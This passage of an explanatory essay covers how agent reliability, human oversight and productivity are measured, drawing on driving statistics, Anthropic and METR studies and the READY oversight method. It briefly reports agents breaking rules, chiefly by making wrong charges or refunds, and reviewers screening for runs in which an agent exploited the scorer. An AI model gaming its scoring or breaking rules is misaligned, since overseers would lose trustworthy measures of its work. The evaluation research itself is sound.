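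The disengagement count also leaves out remote assistance. The automated mode stays on when a remote worker only advises a car, so a Cruise car could have had a remote session every few miles without recording a disengagement. According to an article on techyes, almost every expert considers the count entirely worthless. It is worthless for comparing companies, but an engineering team that keeps the same route, drivers and rule for taking over can learn something from its own trend.

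California's utilities commission now counts long stops instead, which avoids some of these problems because everyone measures two minutes the same way. But people can still dispute the cause of a stop. Waymo objects that, unless an expert reviews each stop, it isn't always possible to tell whether the car needed the help it got.

### Long runs by coding agents

Much of the public data on human help for software agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The paper measures the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

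The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase is evidence about a few ambitious users, but very little evidence about a typical one.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code needs a person's approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

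Newcomers more often approved actions one by one, so they had less reason to interrupt, and counting only interruptions would wrongly suggest that their agents were more independent. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change from approving to monitoring, which seems plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The figures also compare users at different stages, and people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session.

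Long runs and few interruptions can show that users trust an agent without showing that it succeeds. A 45-minute run could produce a working program or only failed attempts while the user is away. A better model may even finish the same job sooner. Anthropic found that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas improvements in the models alone should have produced jumps, and it suggests growing trust as one of the causes. But users can trust an agent more than the evidence justifies. A clerk who has approved 500 refunds without finding an error may stop reading them, and the number of corrections will then fall to zero whether the agent is right 99% of the time or 90%.

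Not all interruptions are failures. By Claude's own classification, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they already had enough help to continue by themselves.

Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to what a buyer needs because they cover both human help and results. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. That is encouraging, but the first figure is an average over sessions and the second covers only the hardest tasks. Claude also judged which sessions succeeded. The study doesn't include the length of the interventions. If the average intervention took twice as long in December as in August, the human time per session would have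 risen by 22%.

Later studies cover more people but do not update those numbers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published in June, draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction. An August study of roughly 250,000 conversations found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). People can still supervise the tasks they delegate, for example by handing over a contract and then checking every line.

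All this evidence concerns one company's products, and the coding data come from a field where results are fairly easy to test. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., December 2025) looked more widely, using 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners. It found that 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Anthropic cites the survey as evidence that production agents tend to be simple and human-supervised.

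The survey is a year old, and its respondents answered before the release of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. It is good evidence of how cautiously companies used agents in 2025, but its ten-step figure is probably too low for late 2026. The figure also doesn't measure what the agents could do, because a team may stop an agent after ten steps simply to check on it.

### Anthropic's estimate for its own research

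In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Such ratings call for caution because the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was far too lenient with freelance work. But deciding who led a project is a different task from deciding whether its result is good, and the ratings could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand for the February study, Claude was nearly always correct when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A similar error in the August ratings would make the 26% figure too low. But if the raters saw only written records, they would miss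 decisions that researchers made in conversation, and might credit Claude with an idea it had only carried out.

Other evidence from the company fits a figure of this size. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If 26% of the work had needed no human time and the rest had gone at its old pace, the same staff could have done about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be smaller, because people supervised the work Claude led, or larger, because Claude also helped with the other 74%.

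An earlier experiment tested Claude's judgment more directly by asking it to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions and comparing its choices with the human researchers'. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing well at such points is part of leading research, but a person had already brought each session to that point.

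The rise from under 1% to 26% is easier to believe than the 26% itself, because a constant bias could not easily produce such a large change if the same raters applied the same instructions in both months. Neither number measures how much human work remained, since "led by Claude" could mean ten minutes of supervision or two days. Anthropic could find out by having researchers log their hours on a random sample of the projects Claude led, and by asking people who haven't seen the model's ratings to judge who led them.

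## Showing that an agent is reliable enough, alone or with human review

Once the retailer has a rule for success and a full count of human help, it has to decide how many test cases are enough. An agent's *reliability* is the probability that it succeeds on a case drawn from its operating domain. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so the retailer has to run the agent on some requests, count the successes and work out which probabilities would plausibly produce that count.

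The calculation is simplest when the agent has no failures. If an agent fails each request with probability p, and the requests are independent, it completes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is the p at which a run without failures would happen only 5% of the time, so the retailer solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 refunds without a failure support the claim that the agent fails at most 1% of the time, while 30 support only a limit of 10%. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

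When there are many failures, it is easier to work with the *lower confidence bound*, the lowest success rate that is plausible given the results. An agent that gets 80 refunds right out of 100 has not shown that it meets an 80% target, because its lower bound at 95% confidence is only about 72%. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would get 80 or more right in about 15% of such tests, so a retailer that accepted 80 out of 100 would approve quite a few agents that miss the target. To show that it meets the target at 95% confidence, an agent needs at least 87 successes in 100 cases or 822 in 1,000. The longer test is worth running mainly when the agent is only a little better than the target.

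### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Crashes killed 32,719 people on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, then p = 0.0000000109, and the number of miles without a death that would support a rate no worse than that, at 95% confidence, is

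n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. The same 100 cars would take roughly 500 years to drive that far. The human rate also changes in the meantime. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because car makers improved their designs.

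Measuring more frequent harms takes far less driving. People reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a comparable rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars, and recommended simulation, pilots and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. The fleet size they assumed is now out of date. At the same optimistic pace, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles would cover 275 million miles in five months, so observed crash rates now matter more in this debate than they could in 2016.

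### Similar cases, severe failures and new versions

All these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose the retailer's 300 clean refunds concern 30 products, with ten requests about each, and the agent always treats requests about the same product alike. The retailer then has only 30 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate is 10% instead of 1%. In practice, the limit would lie somewhere between the two. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI paper about qualifying agents for deployment, requires testers to keep related cases together in the calculation, whether they share a patient, a customer or a site. It also counts several runs of one case as a single case, since handling one easy request correctly 300 times shows very little about how an agent handles other requests.

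A success rate also weights all failures equally. A refund of $40 instead of $14 is a nuisance, but an agent that emails the customer list to a stranger could ruin the retailer. If the retailer will tolerate such a leak at most once in 100,000 requests, by the 3/n rule it needs 300,000 requests without one, which is 30 months of all its traffic. The retailer would do better to give the agent no access to the list. For dangers it can't remove that way, the method of Chatrath and colleagues lets an organization set a limit on severe failures in addition to the required success rate.

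The vendor will have replaced the model long before the 30 months are over. Under Chatrath and colleagues' rules, a material change to the agent, its tools, its environment or the mix of cases requires running the agent again and repeating the whole qualification. Other changes may not require new runs. A retailer that raises its target, or finds that clerks' time costs more than it assumed, can recalculate from the old records. If it changes the definition of success, it can re-score the old runs, provided the records contain everything the new definition depends on. Regulators have their own rules on model updates, which matter most in medicine.

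### Succeeding every time

Two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different patterns. One measure of this is *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds k times in a row on the same task, averaged over the tasks in a test. Chatrath and colleagues credit it to τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. *Pass^k* is much stricter than the similar-looking *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

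Three agents can each succeed 90% of the time on average and still differ in pass^8. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, so its pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or 0.58. The third always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 0.90. A retailer would probably prefer the third agent because it fails on the same tasks every time, so somebody can identify those requests and remove them from the operating domain.

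How much pass^k matters depends on the work. A refund desk handles each request once, so the expected number of wrong refunds depends only on the agent's average success rate. But two customers with the same complaint may get different answers, which is unfair and hard to explain. Consistency matters more for repeated work, such as a sales report that an agent compiles every morning. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the manager should expect a bad report about every ten working days.

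*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer correctly on all sixteen attempts, four at each variant.

The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five answered every question correctly at least once in four attempts, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. Across all 18 models, the gap between the families a model could solve with retries and those it solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

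Still, 85.8% is well above what independent errors would produce. A model that answered each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families, and many of those involve pictures, since visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google allowed for this clustering by keeping each family together when it calculated confidence intervals.

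The scores probably understate how consistent these models are on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The test also doesn't include tool use or long tasks. Its most useful lesson for the retailer is that, if the agent has to judge from a photograph whether a vase arrived broken, the retailer should show it the same vase several times and from several angles.

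### Twelve measures of dependability

An agent can also be undependable in ways that repeated runs of an identical task will not reveal. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures, which they base on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They use "reliability" for qualities that are separate from the success rate, and sort the measures into four groups:

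- Consistency (four measures): whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar actions, take them in a similar order, and cost about the same
- Robustness (three): how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when somebody rewords the instruction
- Predictability (three): whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two
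- Safety (two): how often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations do

The measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A high score is therefore evidence of reliability only when the success rate is also high.

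Predictability includes *calibration*, how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, and *discrimination*, how well its confidence separates successes from failures. An agent can have one without the other. If it reports 80% confidence on every refund and gets 80% of them right, it has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and its confidence scores would not help a clerk find its mistakes.

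Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

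Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. They coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

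Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most violations did little harm. The most common violations in every model were incorrect charges or refunds, so this result is directly relevant to the retailer. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

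The finding that reliability has stalled calls for some caution. Most models already scored close to the maximum on handling tool failures and format changes, so two of the three robustness measures had little room to rise. The overall score also penalizes an agent for reaching the right answer by different routes, which may matter to an auditor but won't matter to a customer. The newest models in the study also predate GPT-6 Astra. The separate results for consistency and discrimination are better evidence than the combined score, and discrimination matters a great deal when people review some of the work.

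### Sending the doubtful cases to people

A retailer whose agent gets 80% of refunds right doesn't have to choose between using it unsupervised and doing without it. It can let the agent settle some requests and send the others to clerks. An *oversight policy* is the rule that decides which of an agent's results or actions go to a human, and when. READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is Chatrath and colleagues' method for choosing such a policy and testing whether the agent and the people together meet a target. For the refund desk it would work like this:

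1. The retailer writes down the success criterion, which can cover how the agent worked as well as the result. It might require, for example, that the agent checked the order before paying.
2. It lists the oversight policies it would consider. In the simplest kind, the agent finishes the case and states its confidence. The shop accepts the result if the confidence reaches a threshold and sends it to a clerk otherwise.
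3. It runs the agent on a set of development cases and chooses the cheapest threshold that meets the target on them, with something to spare.
4. It freezes the threshold, along with everything else about the policy.
5. It tests the frozen policy on held-out cases, which nobody used for the earlier choices, and approves the deployment only if the lower confidence bound reaches the target.

The third step needs only one run of the agent, because the clerk comes in after the agent has finished. The retailer can save the results and work out what each possible threshold would have done with them. If clerks can interrupt the agent partway through, they change what it does next, so the retailer has to run or simulate each policy separately. READY allows for such policies but does not yet include tests on them.

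Freezing matters because whichever of the 50 thresholds does best on the development cases does so partly by luck, and will usually do somewhat worse on new cases. If the policy fails the final test, the retailer needs a fresh set of cases to test an adjusted threshold, because it would otherwise be choosing the policy based on the test cases.

The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h,

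where c is the share of cases the shop accepts without review, a is the success rate among those cases, and h is the success rate of the remaining cases after a clerk has reviewed them.

Suppose two agents, X and Y, each decide 80% of refund requests correctly, and cases reviewed by clerks come out right 95% of the time. X tends to be more confident when it is right. If the shop accepts the 60% of cases about which X is most confident without review, X is right on 92% of them, and overall reliability is 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.932. Y's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so Y is right on 80% of the accepted cases wherever the shop sets the threshold. To reach 93.2% with Y, the shop can accept only 12% of cases without review, since 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.95 = 0.932. On 10,000 requests a month, clerks would have to review 8,800 cases with Y and 4,000 with X, even though the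 two agents would score the same on a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

Now suppose the retailer tests Agent X's frozen policy on 500 held-out requests. The shop accepts 300, of which 276 are right, and clerks review the other 200, of which 190 are right after review. The success rate is again 93.2% (466 of 500), but the lower confidence bound is about 91%. The retailer can therefore approve the policy for a target of 90% but not yet for 93%, even though the observed rate is above 93%.

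### A trial on clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on audits of hospital records. In each case the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer this, it must find the patient's normal creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) and the time of the scan, follow the later blood tests and apply the clinical definition of kidney injury. The agent can answer yes, no, too little data or medically ambiguous, and a correct "too little data" counts as a success.

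The team ran 16 systems on the same 750 cases, randomly split into 375 for development and 375 held out. The oversight policy used each system's stated confidence. The target was 76% reliability, and the threshold had to reach 81% on the development cases to leave a margin. No clinicians took part in the review step, and the team instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would be correct.

The table gives the results for six of the systems. The accuracy column comes from the development cases, and the next three columns come from the held-out cases. The last column is the lowest success rate among reviewed cases at which the policy would still qualify.

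| System | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Review success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none is enough |
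| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost level on accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A standard measure of this discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Sonnet 5 scored 68% and GPT-5.4 scored 60%, where 50% is no better than chance. Across all 16 systems, discrimination had almost no correlation with accuracy, which is evidence that buyers need to measure both.

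GLM-5.2 shows why the final test uses a lower bound. It was among the most accurate systems and needed the least review. Its estimated reliability, 76.2% on 375 cases, was just above the target, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 72.5%, so it failed. Better reviewers would not have changed the result, because they would have seen only 10.9% of the cases. Over a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the development margin and only 46% without it.

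Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only in a formal sense, because people would check every audit and the agent would complete none independently. It used only five different confidence values, and no threshold reached 81% on the development cases unless people reviewed everything.

Coarse confidence values make comparisons at a single reliability target rather noisy. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9% and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen had no usable confidence threshold near the target, so its policy overshot to 87.4% reliability. A buyer should compare agents over a range of targets before concluding that one needs less supervision.

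A target of 76% is low for clinical work, but at a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. This was partly due to the study's design. With the five-point margin, a policy had to reach 90% on the development cases, which is exactly what reviewing every case would achieve under the team's assumption. A smaller margin or better reviewers would have left more work to the agents.

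### How good the reviewers are

These results depend heavily on the assumption that 90% of reviewed cases come out right. Readers can test it with the last column of the table, since Chatrath and colleagues report that column's figure for every system. Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified at 90%, but GPT-5.6-Luna would fail if the true rate were just over one percentage point lower. At 80%, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 would also fail, leaving twelve. At 70%, only GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 would still qualify.

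There are good reasons to expect human reviewers to fall short. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. They also cite research identifying overreliance as a central failure of human review. A reviewer who sees a fluent, well-organized audit with the wrong verdict may agree with it. Reviewers can also give false assurance if they lack the time or knowledge to check the agent's work.

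The reviewed cases are also harder than average if the agent's confidence scores are informative. Agent X gets 62% of its low-confidence refunds right, compared with 92% of the rest, and many of the features that confuse an agent, such as a missing receipt or two orders on the same day, will confuse a clerk too. If only 85% of these cases come out right after review, the shop's overall reliability with X falls from 93.2% to 89.2%. Agent Y's reviewed cases are a typical mix, so their success rate stays at 95%, and Y could match 89.2% with 61% review. X still needs much less review than Y, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 21. Assuming the same value of h for both agents therefore overestimates the advantage of the one with the better confidence scores.

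Reviewers can make the results worse. If the shop accepted only the cases where X's confidence was very high, X might be right on 98% of them. Sending some of those cases to clerks who get 95% right would add errors as well as cost. In the formula, review helps only where h is higher than the agent's success rate on the same cases.

The retailer can measure h instead of assuming it. It can take a few hundred cases that the policy sent to clerks, let the clerks handle them as usual, and have a senior colleague decide each case independently, without seeing the agent's answer or the clerk's. If the clerks get 190 of 200 right, the lower confidence bound on h is about 92%, and a cautious retailer would use that in the formula instead of 95%. Every month, the retailer should also add some refunds it knows are wrong to the clerks' normal queue, to check that they are still reading the cases they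 approve.

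## Measuring what changes when agents are put to work

Suppose the refund agent and its clerks together now get 93 refunds in 100 right. The retailer still can't tell how much it has gained, because a completed task doesn't always bring a benefit. The agent might file 400 claims a month for lost parcels, when the couriers would have paid 300 of them automatically. Clerks also spend time checking its work. The agent might also write a weekly report on why customers return things, which counts as a completed task but has no effect if nobody in the purchasing department opens it.

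### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

To measure the benefit, the retailer has to estimate what would have happened without the agent. It could do this by *randomly assigning* each request to the agent or a clerk. With enough requests, both groups contain about the same mix of easy and hard cases, so a difference in cost or quality probably comes from the agent. The main flaw is that people may choose which tasks enter the experiment. A clerk who hates disputes about broken furniture may give them all to the agent instead of letting them be assigned at random, and the experiment then misses the cases in which the agent helps most.

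*Randomly assigning people* avoids that problem, because each clerk has the agent for all of their work or none of it. But people differ a lot, and experiments usually include few of them. If clerks' speeds vary with a standard deviation of 25% of the average, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 11%. A real saving of 10% would usually be hard to distinguish from chance. Two groups of 200 would reduce the standard error to 2.5%, but few retailers have 400 clerks.

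In a *staggered introduction*, teams get the agent in different months, and the teams still waiting serve as the comparison. Companies often introduce software this way anyway, so a study can collect a lot of data at little expense. But managers rarely choose the order at random. If the keenest team goes first, its enthusiasm may account for part of its improvement.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of customer support, followed 5,172 support workers as their company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. People still handled every conversation in this study, so the retailer should expect something similar only if it uses AI to advise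 its clerks.

A *before-and-after comparison* is the cheapest design and the easiest to misread, because the effects of other changes can be mistaken for the agent's. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated that an internal index of Anthropic's model capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The index alone can't show which explanation is right, because AI use and spending rose together.

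The tasks people give to agents can also change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, a caveat the Russian technology site iXBT noted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If staff learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the models had not improved.

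### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR's first trial of AI at work used tools that are now long out of date, but it remains a good example of careful measurement. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large software projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

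The team measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

with an adjustment for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. Developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting one task into three or writing longer code. S came out at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The tasks took longer with AI.

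The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output or doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

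Becker and colleagues cautioned that the slowdown might not occur on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, because the developers they studied knew their projects so well that the AI had less to contribute. The finding about beliefs is probably still more reliable than the finding about speed. People who had just done the work misjudged the effect by 39 percentage points, so an organization shouldn't rely on its staff's estimates of how much time an agent saves them. Surveys can still show how much people value a tool. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power to keep coding agents for three months.

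A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero.

The sampling had gone wrong because developers were now reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

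A few such omissions can hide a large benefit. A developer might have ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI then reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, or by 45%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the experiment, the measured benefit is zero.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another and couldn't say how long either took. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI was likely speeding up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. It has considered running shorter experiments with higher pay, using fixed tasks that participants can't choose, and randomizing people instead of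 tasks. Randomizing people would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but it would make recruitment harder because half the participants would have to give up AI entirely.

### More code, but not as much more software

Studies that count output give much larger numbers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the company later reverted didn't rise.

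That result is encouraging but has limits. If the number of changes doubles and the share reverted stays constant, the number of reverted changes doubles too. Developers told to double their output also have a reason to split their work into smaller changes. And developers don't revert every faulty change, because they miss some faults and often fix a bug with another change instead.

Code review was also under strain. The company's pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Approvals without a comment roughly doubled. He and colleagues concluded that the company had kept pace by letting more work skip human review,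 rather than by getting reviewers to work faster.

Other evidence on review is consistent with this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A research review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. Quality looks worse in these data than in He and colleagues' study of their company, which may have had different review standards and a different definition of failure.

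Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards its users. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using a matched event study, which is related to staggered introduction. In a matched event study, researchers match people who adopt a tool with similar people who haven't, and compare the two groups before and after the adoption. This design can't fully separate the tool's effect from the effect of whatever led people to adopt it. For example, someone may get an agent when starting an ambitious project, and would have written more code anyway.

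Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% once they had autonomous ones. But MIT Sloan reports that these developers worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than those without AI. On these figures, each release involves more than twice as many commits as before. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

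They explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for scarce human work. A standard production formula shows how strong this effect is. If A is the amount of coding, H is the human effort at the other stages, and both have equal weight (an assumption for illustration), then

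output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25. Raising A from 1 to 2.8 while H stays at 1 increases output by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would increase it by only 26%.

The studies therefore don't contradict one another. METR's first trial measured time per task for experts using early-2025 tools, while the later studies counted output and included much better agents. A developer can also finish more tasks while each one takes longer. If a two-hour task takes 2 hours 20 minutes with an agent, but the developer can run two tasks at once, an eight-hour day produces nearly seven finished tasks instead of four. The extra tasks help users only if reviewers can keep up and someone wanted the work done.

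### Time horizons

METR also publishes a measure that people often mistake for evidence about work. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, where the length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. For some tasks, it relies on estimates.
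2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate as task length increases, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = k × log₂(h ÷ t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.8 the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 2^(1.39/k). The smaller k is, the further apart the two horizons are.

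*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR could barely find its limit, and METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success in early 2026. Current models are stronger, and Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the best can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but Todd extrapolated this from a general capability index.

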